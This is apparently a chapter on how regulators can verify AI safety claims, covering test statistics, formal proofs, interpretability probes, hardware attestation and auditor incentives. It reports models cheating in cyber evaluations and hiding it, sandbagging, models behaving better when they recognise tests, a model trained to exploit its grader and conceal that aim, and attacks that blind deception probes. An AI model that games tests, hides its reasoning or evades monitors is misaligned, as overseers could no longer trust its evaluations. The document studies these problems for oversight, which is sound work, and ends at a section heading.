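Suppose the law says that a customer-service agent may reveal one customer's data to another in no more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. A tester runs *n* conversations and sees no leak. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate so high that a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. The boundary is where

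*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. To support a limit of 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 clean tests. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the same rule to surgeons. A surgeon who has performed an operation 100 times without a death can rule out only death rates above about 3%.

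A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester would need about 47,000 tests. Retesting is a bigger problem for a regulator. A system that only just exceeds the limit has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a developer tests ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and the developer can submit that one. A regulator therefore needs to know about every test the developer ran.

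Computers can generate and grade thirty thousand chatbot conversations overnight. But a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 may be too loose. At that rate, a service that handles ten million conversations a day would still fail a thousand times daily. For a failure that could kill many people, regulators might set a limit of one in a billion, which would take three billion tests without a failure to verify.

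### Why testing alone cannot show that failures are very rare

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines the requirement that catastrophic failures in civil aircraft occur less than once in a billion hours of operation. The requirement is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

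Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who knows only that a program has run for *t₀* hours without failing. Under their model of ignorance, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is *t₀*/(*t₀* + *t*), so the observer can give even odds that it will last as long again as it already has. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours therefore require a billion hours of testing, which Bloomfield and Rushby put at around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once. The same arithmetic explains why it takes so many miles to show that a driverless car is safe.

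Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In test data from one command-and-control system, the average time between failures grew less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers have to rebuild some of their confidence in the system after each repair. Developers who retrain a model to remove an unwanted behavior face the same difficulty.

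A good track record is limited evidence that a company's next model will be safe. If a company's methods have succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about them, Littlewood and Strigini estimate the chance of success next time as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After nine safe models, that is 10/11, or about 91%. The estimate assumes that the tenth model resembles the first nine, which is doubtful when each is much more capable than the last.

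Testers can claim more if they have other reasons to trust a system. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a way to combine those reasons with test results. If engineers are already 95% confident that a system contains no faults, then *n* hours of testing without a failure make it likely that the next 10*n* hours will also be free of failures. An aircraft maker that expects 100,000 flying hours in the first year could start with 10,000 hours of tests, then use the first year's record to support the second year of flying. Passengers in the first year bear more risk, but the risk is acceptable from the start. The initial 95% confidence comes from a detailed understanding of the design. Nobody understands a large neural network that well, so applying the method to one would amount to putting it into use and hoping it doesn't fail.

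In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their earlier conclusion but denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what tests can show. Faster computers allow much longer simulated tests, but the main doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and the grading correct. In AI testing, for example, a developer could simulate a billion conversations, with one model playing the customer and another grading the results, and still know little about how the system would perform with real customers.

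### When the test stops matching the use

The 3/*n* rule holds only if the tests are independent, resemble real use and are run on the system that people will get. If a developer makes 30,000 test conversations by rewording 300 originals, those conversations may provide little more evidence than 300 independent tests, which would support a bound of only 1 in 100. The grading must also be accurate, because if an automated grader misses half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

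Tests stop matching actual use when users adapt. A tester who samples last month's conversations can't include a trick published next week. Once the trick is public, a failure that happened by accident once in 100,000 conversations can happen whenever a user wants it to. A failure rate from random tests can therefore help estimate the risk of accidents, such as a billing agent's mistakes, but it is almost useless for estimating the risk of deliberate misuse.

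Inputs can also shift without anyone meaning harm. Suppose the customer-service agent leaks data in 1% of conversations where the customer changes language halfway through, and such conversations make up 0.5% of the total. The overall rate is 1 in 20,000, which meets the limit. If the company expands abroad and their share grows to 5%, the rate becomes 1 in 2,000, five times the limit, although the agent hasn't changed.

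The agent often does change. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, uses the term "configuration drift" for results that go out of date because the developer changed something around the model. Adding a tool, loosening a filter or sending some users to a different model can change the risk even if the weights stay the same. A strict regulator would require all 30,000 tests to be repeated after each change. That is practical when the tests are automatic, but not when they take biologists weeks.

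### *Bounding the Black Box*

In *Bounding the Black Box* (April 2026), Levy and Perl of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem propose a way to turn statistical tests into a legal certificate. A public authority would first publish the highest acceptable probability of failure, *δ*, and the range of disturbances the certificate covers, *ε*. Their example is a car's emergency braking system, whose camera has to recognise pedestrians despite glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise.

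The developer then takes an image that the neural network classifies correctly and makes many random variations of it within *ε*. For each variation, the developer records the highest score the network gives any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), perhaps after a mathematical adjustment, the developer can calculate how often a wrong answer would score high enough to cause a mistake. The developer repeats this for a random sample of images, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the resulting upper bound is at most *δ*.

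The developer can use the bell curve to estimate the probability of mistakes it hasn't observed. If a mistake requires a score six standard deviations above the average, its probability under the curve is about one in a billion, even if the developer has tried only a thousand variations. But the estimate depends on scores still following the curve that far from the average, which a thousand variations can't confirm.

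Levy and Perl's braking-system example is an illustration, with *δ* set at the aviation figure of one failure in a billion hours. They report no test data for such a system and no measured bound. Their evidence of accuracy comes from earlier studies of the same tools. In tests on aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, small enough for an exact calculation, the estimates were within 1% of the true values. In tests of language models with random typing errors, the estimated shares of unaffected outputs were 94.44% and 93.94%, and the true shares were 94.61% and 93.84%.

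These are good estimates, but they don't show that the method works for very rare failures. An error of 0.17 percentage points hardly matters if the limit is one failure in ten, but it is more than a million times the limit if the limit is one in a billion. Sampling error is another obstacle. Levy and Perl calculate the margin for it with Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that makes few assumptions and is therefore cautious. With this formula, a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence requires more than two billion billion images.

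A buyer could also overestimate what the certificate covers. The procedure starts from images that the network already gets right, so a pedestrian it misses in perfect conditions doesn't count against it. The disturbances are random, so the certificate doesn't cover deliberate attempts to cause a failure, and the guarantee doesn't apply if conditions move outside *ε*. Levy and Perl acknowledge that language models often fail the bell-curve requirement when the disturbance is a typing error, and that the formal guarantee then doesn't hold.

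The method therefore suits sensors better than chatbots, and it can't support the claim about biological weapons, because the danger there comes from people searching for the one request that works. Its best feature is legal, since no test can begin until an authority publicly states the failure rate it will accept, and anyone with access to the system can repeat the test and challenge the certificate.

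### Finding a capability and failing to find one

If a red team gets a working attack out of a model, it refutes any claim by the developer that the model can't produce one, but no number of failed attempts can prove that claim. A failure shows only that those testers didn't succeed with the prompts, tools and time they had. A regulator should therefore give a negative result only as much weight as the testers' effort justifies.

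The testing effort is often small. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that UK AISI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators who can test only the commercial product also can't see what the model would do without its filters. Better elicitation (drawing out a model's abilities) includes removing the filters, giving the model tools and training it further on the task. A model might also hold back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and AISI has been experimenting with ways to detect it.

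A positive result can also mislead, because the model may have cheated. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined for cheating tried it in some cybersecurity tests, for example by looking up the solution online or attacking the software that ran the test. The models didn't reliably admit this when asked, and they often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. An evaluator therefore has to read the record of what a model did before crediting it with a skill. Even when cheating makes a run useless as evidence of capability, the run can still be good evidence that the model tends to break rules, which may include rules set by a customer.

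### Models that recognise tests

Cohen and colleagues' objection that an agent may recognise a test applies to any measurement of a tendency, and current models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three large American companies in the study scored higher than that company's earlier models. Because the study asked the models directly, its results show how well they can detect tests, but not how often they consider whether they are being tested when no one asks.

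A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. The best evidence that it can comes from experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) summarises. A model misbehaved covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about whether it was in a test, and less often when they added such reasoning. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, offers weaker evidence. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks in which it suspected a test and 39% of the other hazardous tasks. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since the most obviously dangerous tasks may also look most like tests. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulation and that refusing might be the correct answer, but it carried out the instruction.

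The 3/*n* rule can fail when a model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in those. Then only about 300 of 30,000 tests provide evidence about its behaviour in use, and a run without failures supports an upper limit on the failure rate of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. If the model recognises every test, running more tests provides no evidence about its behaviour in use.

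Evaluators have tried to make their tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues gave four models chances to sabotage safety research in a simulated AI company, and found no sabotage. The models could barely distinguish the simulation's ordinary coding tasks from real ones, but they could still pick out the sabotage scenarios, probably because such opportunities are rare in normal work. Two Claude models raised the possibility that they were being tested in 13% to 36% of cases, depending on the model and settings. Souly and colleagues warn that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident of getting away with it, so their result is some evidence of good behaviour but doesn't rule out a model of that kind.

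Developers can also compare how often a model mentions being tested during tests and during real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found similar rates for most of the developer's safety tests, which is mildly reassuring, but it adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers could distinguish test prompts from real ones by the activity inside all six models they studied. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model because the model so often remarked that it was in a test. A law that relies on testing should allow for evaluators to reach no verdict, and state whether the developer may release the model anyway.

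A model can also mistake the real world for a test. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude was told during an outside partner's security tests that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a faulty set-up had connected it to the open internet. After a similar incident in its own testing, UK AISI reported mixed evidence on how far the agent believed the situation was fictional. Unless evaluators can determine what an agent believed, they can't tell whether one that attacks in a test would hold back if it knew the target was real.

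### What evaluators need to see

Many outside evaluators can only send a model questions and read its answers, which researchers call black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs at least this much access. The answers are direct evidence of what the system does, and the method works however the developer built it. A developer's documents might describe a system that differs from the one on sale.

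*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that evaluators also need access to the model's internals, such as its weights and the activity inside it, and records of how the developer trained and tested it. The two positions are compatible, because a system's answers can show that it fails but are poor evidence that it won't. The table shows what evaluators can learn with more access.

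| Access | What an evaluator can do | What may still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Run benchmarks, red-team, count failures | Abilities that filters or weak prompts hide; good behaviour that depends on recognising the test |
| Some internals and substantial information | Read off how likely the model is to give a particular answer; check the developer's own results | Abilities that appear only after further training |
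| Full internals and records | Train the model further; alter its internal activity; compare all versions and test runs | Dangers that nobody thought to look for |

Access to a model's internals helps with two of the problems above. An evaluator who can see the probabilities that a model assigns to its next words can calculate the chance of a particular rare answer without waiting for it to appear, but only for wording the evaluator has thought of. An evaluator with full access can also weaken the internal signals that distinguish tests from real use and see whether the model then behaves worse. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which such changes altered safety-relevant behaviour. Records help with the retesting problem because they show how many versions failed before one passed.

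More access takes more time and trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of assurance. The lowest takes a few weeks and requires little more than the ability to query the model, and companies have already tried it. The second takes months and includes interviews with staff. The third requires a commitment of several years, and the fourth would involve continuous checks meant to catch a company deliberately deceiving its auditors. A licensing authority that had to decide within weeks could get only the lowest level of assurance.

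Access also creates risks, because someone who can retrain a model and study its filters learns how to defeat them and could leak or misuse that knowledge. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage this with controlled interfaces, temporary accounts and secure rooms, as other industries do. They suggest that access to a model's answers alone might be enough for a minor update, and that full access suits a model with a large jump in capability. But someone would have to judge the size of the jump before running the tests that measure it, when only the developer has much evidence.

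## What proof and inspection can establish

However much access evaluators have, a test covers only the cases they try, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every case in a range, including ones nobody thought of. Some researchers therefore want regulators to require such proofs for the most dangerous systems.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that, above some level of risk, developers should have to provide a quantitative guarantee that a system is safe. Its seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper points out that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. It also compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4%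 per decade.

### The three parts of a guarantee

The guarantee starts with a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification then defines, in the same mathematical terms, which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or an upper limit on the probability that the system doesn't meet it. Other people can check the proof.

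For the delivery robot in the earlier example, the world model would cover how quickly the robot brakes on wet pavement and how people move around it. The specification might allow one collision in a million trips. Because nobody can predict what a particular pedestrian will do, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model can include everything a pedestrian might do, and the proof must hold for all of it. The drawback is excessive caution, because a robot that has to be safe even if someone runs out from behind any parked van will barely move.

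Specifications are harder to write for a chatbot. A law might require that it never give harmful advice, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether advice does harm can depend on countless facts about the world, and that people disagree about what counts as harm. The law could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but a verifier would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. The biological-weapons claim has the same problem, because a formal specification would have to distinguish an attacker's question from an identical one asked by a vaccine researcher.

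### Bounding a network's output

When the specification is precise, software can already prove facts about neural networks. Suppose a tiny network sets the robot's speed *y*, in metres per second, from the distance *x*, in metres, to the nearest person. It has two neurons, each of which passes on a positive number and turns a negative one into zero:

*h₁ = max(0, x)*

*h₂ = max(0, x − 1)*

*y = h₁ − h₂*

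The robot's speed depends on how far it is from a person. It stands still when someone is touching it, moves faster as the distance increases to one metre, and holds a speed of 1 metre per second beyond that. A regulator wants proof that it never exceeds 1.5 metres per second when a person is within two metres. A tester could try thousands of distances and still leave the distances between them untested.

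The simplest method of proof puts the whole range through the network instead of a single number. If *x* is between 0 and 2, then *h₁* is between 0 and 2 and *h₂* is between 0 and 1, so the speed can't exceed 2 − 0 = 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim. Both neurons respond to the same distance, so *h₁* reaches 2 only when *h₂* is 1, and the method ignores this.

A better method keeps *x* in the formulas. Over this range *h₁* equals *x*, and *h₂* is never less than *x* − 1, so

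*y ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1*

This one line proves the claim for every distance from zero to two metres. The proof doesn't cover a sensor that misreads the distance, because it starts from the number the network receives.

In larger networks, even these bounds are often too loose. The software then splits the problem into cases, based on whether a given neuron's input is positive or negative, and bounds each case separately. If the bounds leave this unsettled for fifty neurons, there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, more than a thousand trillion, so the software has to rule out most of them in large groups.

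### What current tools can prove

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how thirteen such tools performed in July. For each problem, a tool had to prove a property or find a counterexample within a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the better method above with splitting each problem into cases. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. The table shows its results on some of the networks.

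| Network | Parameters | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Gives suitable turn advice across ranges of position and speed | Solved all 186 problems |
| Text filters | 4,000 | Keeps its verdict when someone rewords a sentence | Proved 418; found counterexamples to 662 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Keeps its label when pixels change slightly | Proved 123 of 200 |
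| Large image classifier | 138 million | Keeps its label when selected pixels change | Proved all 18 |

Verification tools have improved quickly. When researchers first studied the collision-avoidance networks, some proofs took days and others never finished. Three tools can now solve every one of those problems, taking no more than about two minutes on each. But the largest open language models have around a trillion parameters, thousands of times as many as the largest network in the competition. They are also transformers, which the winning tool had trouble verifying even at a tiny fraction of that size.

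The kind of property being proved is a bigger obstacle than the size of the network. All of these properties concern ranges of numbers, often small changes to an input whose correct answer is already known. The text filters, which detect when a user asks for medical advice or asks whether they are talking to a machine, come closest to a chatbot's safeguards. But each filter takes as input 30 numbers that a separate language model has computed from the sentence, and the proof leaves out that language model. The proof also covers only rewordings whose numbers fall inside a chosen box, and an attacker's rewording might fall outside it.

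Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, though this makes them somewhat less accurate. One image classifier in the competition labelled 84% of test images correctly, and the winning tool could prove for 66% that very slight changes to the image would not change the label. For a version trained to withstand changes four times as large, the figures were 57% and 35%.

The tools also make mistakes. Eight of the thirteen, including the winner, gave a wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once; the winner did so once. Another tool reported proofs of all 200 vision-transformer properties. It may be better at these problems, but the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed them, had removed nearly all the false properties, so a tool that approved everything would have scored just as well. Ladner and colleagues eventually want each tool to output a proof that separate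 software can check. A regulator has even more reason to insist on this, because it could then rely on a small, well-studied checker instead of a large and changing tool.

### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, the main objection to formal proof was that experts could spend years on a single program. AI has greatly reduced the work required. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Those proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's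 *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). AI also builds verification tools. Claude Code wrote most of Vibecheck in two months, and Vibecheck finished second in the verification competition, with no wrong answers in the main track.

These proofs are unusually good evidence because nobody has to trust the AI that wrote them. A checker examines every step, so even if the model is dishonest, a false step can pass only if the checker has a fault. A safety report by the same model would deserve much less confidence.

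But checking a proof doesn't establish that the proved statement is the one that matters. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the library proofs show that a program will exit normally, without a crash or memory error, when it starts from one of 239 entry points and receives less than 64 megabytes of input on a modelled computer. A library could satisfy this and still unpack a file into the wrong contents. Likewise, a valid proof that MCAS met its requirements would not have made the Boeing 737 MAX safe, because the requirements were incomplete.

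People therefore have to read the specification closely, which still takes a lot of work. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that most of the human labour went into definitions and statements, which needed dozens of rounds of review. For a full cryptographic protocol, a reviewer may have to read a thousand lines. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), whose company sells help with specification and modelling, agree in *The proof is in the spec* that these are now the bottleneck. If an AI also wrote the specification, people would again have to trust the AI, because it could choose a statement that is easy to prove and leaves out the danger.

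Errors can also exist in the software that a verified program runs on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how a programmer tested a verified compression program with many unusual inputs and found a memory error in the Lean runtime, which the proof had assumed was correct.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can describe the world accurately enough for a proof to mean much. By Dalrymple and colleagues' own formula, if the world model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a proof about *n* steps supports a real-world guarantee of only (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With a 0.1% chance of error per step, an agent that takes 1,000 steps has a guarantee of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. To reach 99.9% over the same number of steps, the chance of error per step would have to be about one in a million.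 That accuracy may be possible for a robot arm in a cage, but it is hard to imagine for an agent that negotiates with strangers by email.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model produces a weak guarantee instead of a false one. They add that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Both points are fair, though a weak guarantee may not be enough to support a licence. Explicit assumptions also give a regulator something to challenge.

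They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so accurate world models must be possible. This may be true, but it doesn't follow that people could obtain such a model in a form they could audit.

In June, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, announced a proof, based on the logic of the mathematician Kurt Gödel, that supports continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. This gives critics another argument, because a one-time certificate fits poorly with that approach.

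Defenders can argue for a narrower use of verification, where it has a good record. Formally verified components, including an operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers in an American military research programme that used real vehicles, including a helicopter. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* lists recent efforts to verify hardware designs, AI-written programs and the code that runs on graphics chips. Such verification doesn't show that a model is safe, but it can strengthen the software around the model. For example, a proof could show that an agent's programs can reach the internet only through a monitored channel, or that the system guarding a model's weights has no memory errors for a thief to exploit.

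Such a proof would still depend on someone setting up the software correctly. Proving the isolation software correct would not have prevented the Anthropic incidents described earlier unless the proof also covered the faulty set-up.

### How Safeguarded AI changed course

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since mid-2024 through a programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple led it at first, and Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper with him, now directs it. Its original aim was to show that frontier AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper", which would check its outputs before they took effect.

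ARIA (2025) explained in November 2025 that it had stopped a planned strand of machine-learning research because it expected AI companies to develop many of the necessary abilities anyway, and because Dalrymple thought the competition for funding would probably produce no winner. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, moves the £18 million set aside for that strand into tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

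On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA announces £22 million for eight projects that will test whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are secure. Their targets include code that runs on millions of Android devices and systems that contain AI agents. In the May plan, the open-source toolkit and the main demonstrations were still goals, and the programme was due to end in late 2027. The programme has moved from proving that powerful AI is safe towards using powerful AI to prove that other software is secure. This is a sensible response to the evidence, but it leaves regulators without a working example of the original idea.

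### Looking inside the model

Nobody has a formal specification of honesty, but an inspector may be able to find signs of dishonesty inside a model. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network's internal activity means. One of their simplest tools is a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise a pattern of activity, such as the one that accompanies deceptive answers.

In 2025 Apollo Research tested such probes on a version of Meta's Llama model with 70 billion parameters. When set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers in the tests. If a service gave a million answers, 100 of them deceptive, a probe would catch at least 95 but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. An alarm is therefore a good reason to look more closely, but weak evidence of deception by itself.

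A probe's failure to detect deception is also hard to interpret, because deception in real use may not resemble the examples used to train the probe. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey et al., 2024) describes attacks that cut some probes' detection of harmful requests from 100% to zero. A developer could cause a similar problem by training a model until the probe no longer detected deception, since the training might remove the pattern the probe detects without stopping the deception. A verifier should therefore keep some of its probes secret.

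Inspection has done well in a harder trial. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded it and to conceal this aim, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong. The three teams that could search the training data as well as question the model succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. The result is therefore better evidence for giving inspectors full access than for any single technique. The teams also knew that something was wrong with the model, whereas a regulator might not know this and would have to decide when to stop looking.

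Researchers can sometimes trace how a model reaches an answer. Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 and reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. In one case, the model added two numbers by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit, but when asked how it had done so, it described the method taught in school. A model's account of its own reasoning is therefore poor evidence of how it reached an answer.

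In the safety case for biological weapons, these methods could best support claim 5, that the model behaves in tests as it does in use, because an inspector can weaken the model's ability to recognize tests and then rerun them. They offer less support for a claim that the model lacks dangerous knowledge, because an inspector who finds none may have looked in the wrong place. For now, a regulator could reasonably delay a release over an inspection's findings, but it shouldn't approve one only because the inspection found nothing.

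### Is the tested system the one in use?

Tests, proofs and inspections all concern a particular version of a system, and customers may get a different one. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, compared answers from 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had published. Eleven services gave measurably different answers. Providers can have innocent reasons, such as compressing a model to save money, but the tests of the original no longer fully apply. Ammann lists the problem among the programme's open questions, since a regulator needs good reason to believe that a proof concerns the system it is examining.

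The table compares four ways to check. The costs for the last two come from studies published in 2024 and have probably fallen since.

| Method | What it shows | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital fingerprint of the weights | Two files are identical | Minutes of computing | The server may be running another file |
| Comparing answers | The service behaves like the tested model on chosen prompts | The price of the queries | Misses rare differences |
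| Hardware attestation | A chip vouches for the software it has loaded | Slows typical queries by less than 7% on Nvidia's H100 | Someone with physical access may forge it |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A given answer came from the committed weights | Up to 15 minutes for one run of a 13-billion-parameter model | Too slow for every answer |

With attestation, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software as it loads and signs it with a secret key from the manufacturer. A verifier can compare that fingerprint with the one for the tested version. This is practical for everyday use, but it depends on the key staying secret. In October 2025, academic researchers extracted keys from Intel and AMD server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000, and showed that they could forge attestations. Their attack required physical access to the machine. The company that owns the machine has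 that access, so a regulator overseeing the company should still worry about forgery, even if a customer who fears only outside hackers may not need to.

A zero-knowledge proof can show that an answer came from a particular model without anyone having to trust a chip. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, then proves mathematically that those weights produced the answer, without revealing them. At the study's 15 minutes per proof, proving ten million runs a day would keep about 100,000 graphics processors busy, while spot-checking 1,000 runs a day would need only eleven. If the developer had used a different model for 1% of answers, the chance that 1,000 random checks would all miss it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The developer would have to record its answers before learning which ones the verifier would check. Frontier models are much larger than the one in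 the study, so each proof would take more computation.

Any method a regulator chooses has to cover more than the weights. A customer of Claude Fable 5, for example, depends as much on the safeguards that pass some questions to another model as on Fable 5 itself. The fingerprint must therefore include the filters, the instructions and the rules for choosing a model, and it will change whenever the developer updates any of them. Apple already handles frequent changes in Private Cloud Compute, the service that runs its larger AI models. It publishes a record of every software version in use, and iPhones send data only to a server that can show it is running one of those versions.

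## Whether the verifiers can be trusted

Apple can prove which software its servers run, but somebody still has to test a system and report honestly on the results. Boeing's own employees did much of this work for its aircraft. An outside verifier avoids that conflict of interest but has another if the developer chooses it, pays it or decides what it may see.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomised trial with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

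Since 1996, the state's most polluting plants have had to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution in the air and wastewater, and send a report to the regulator. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its right to conduct audits. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then about $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

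The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system and left the rest to hire auditors as before. Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat rate of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

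Late in the second year, the engineers also visited some plants that still hired their own auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for soot and dust, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

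The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Auditors' readings rose by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the engineers', which removed nearly 70% of the under-reporting. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution when the plant wasn't paying them, so the difference came from the incentives and not just from better firms joining the new system. Some auditors still cheated, since 39% of the soot and dust readings under the new system fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

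Pollution fell too. About six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at those in the comparison group. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of this gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers limit the influence of extreme readings. The improvement came mostly from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The worst polluters had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or power to about a tenth of the plants.

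### From factories to frontier models

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries, but the basic conflict of interest is common. They cite research finding that one credit rating agency's internal monitoring staff judged investments more accurately than the staff who dealt with paying clients.

Gujarat's original safeguards achieved little, which may be the most useful finding for AI. The state already had certificates for auditors, limits on how long they could keep a client, and the threat of expulsion, but auditors still invented readings. Lawmakers now propose several of the same measures for AI verifiers.

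The trial can't show which of its changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, for example, better-paid auditors could still take bribes, and repeat measurements would do less if plants could still hire auditors known for leniency. A law that copied only one of the changes might not produce the same results.

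Repeat measurements also work best when two honest people should get the same answer. Engineers can agree on how much soot comes out of a chimney. A second team of AI evaluators could re-count how often a model refuses dangerous requests, if it had the same version of the model. A judgment that a model is unlikely to sabotage its developer's research would be much harder to check, because two careful teams could reasonably disagree.

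Frontier AI also differs from the trial in scale. In the trial's first year, 42 firms audited hundreds of plants, so random assignment gave each plant a real chance of getting a strict auditor. There are only about five frontier developers and few organisations able to evaluate their models. Spot checks would also deter less. If each reading has an independent 20% chance of being remeasured, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of escaping every check. A verifier that writes one report a year, checked at the same rate, would escape 80% of the time. A regulator of frontier AI should therefore have someone re-examine every report, which is affordable when there are so few.

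### METR's reviews of Anthropic

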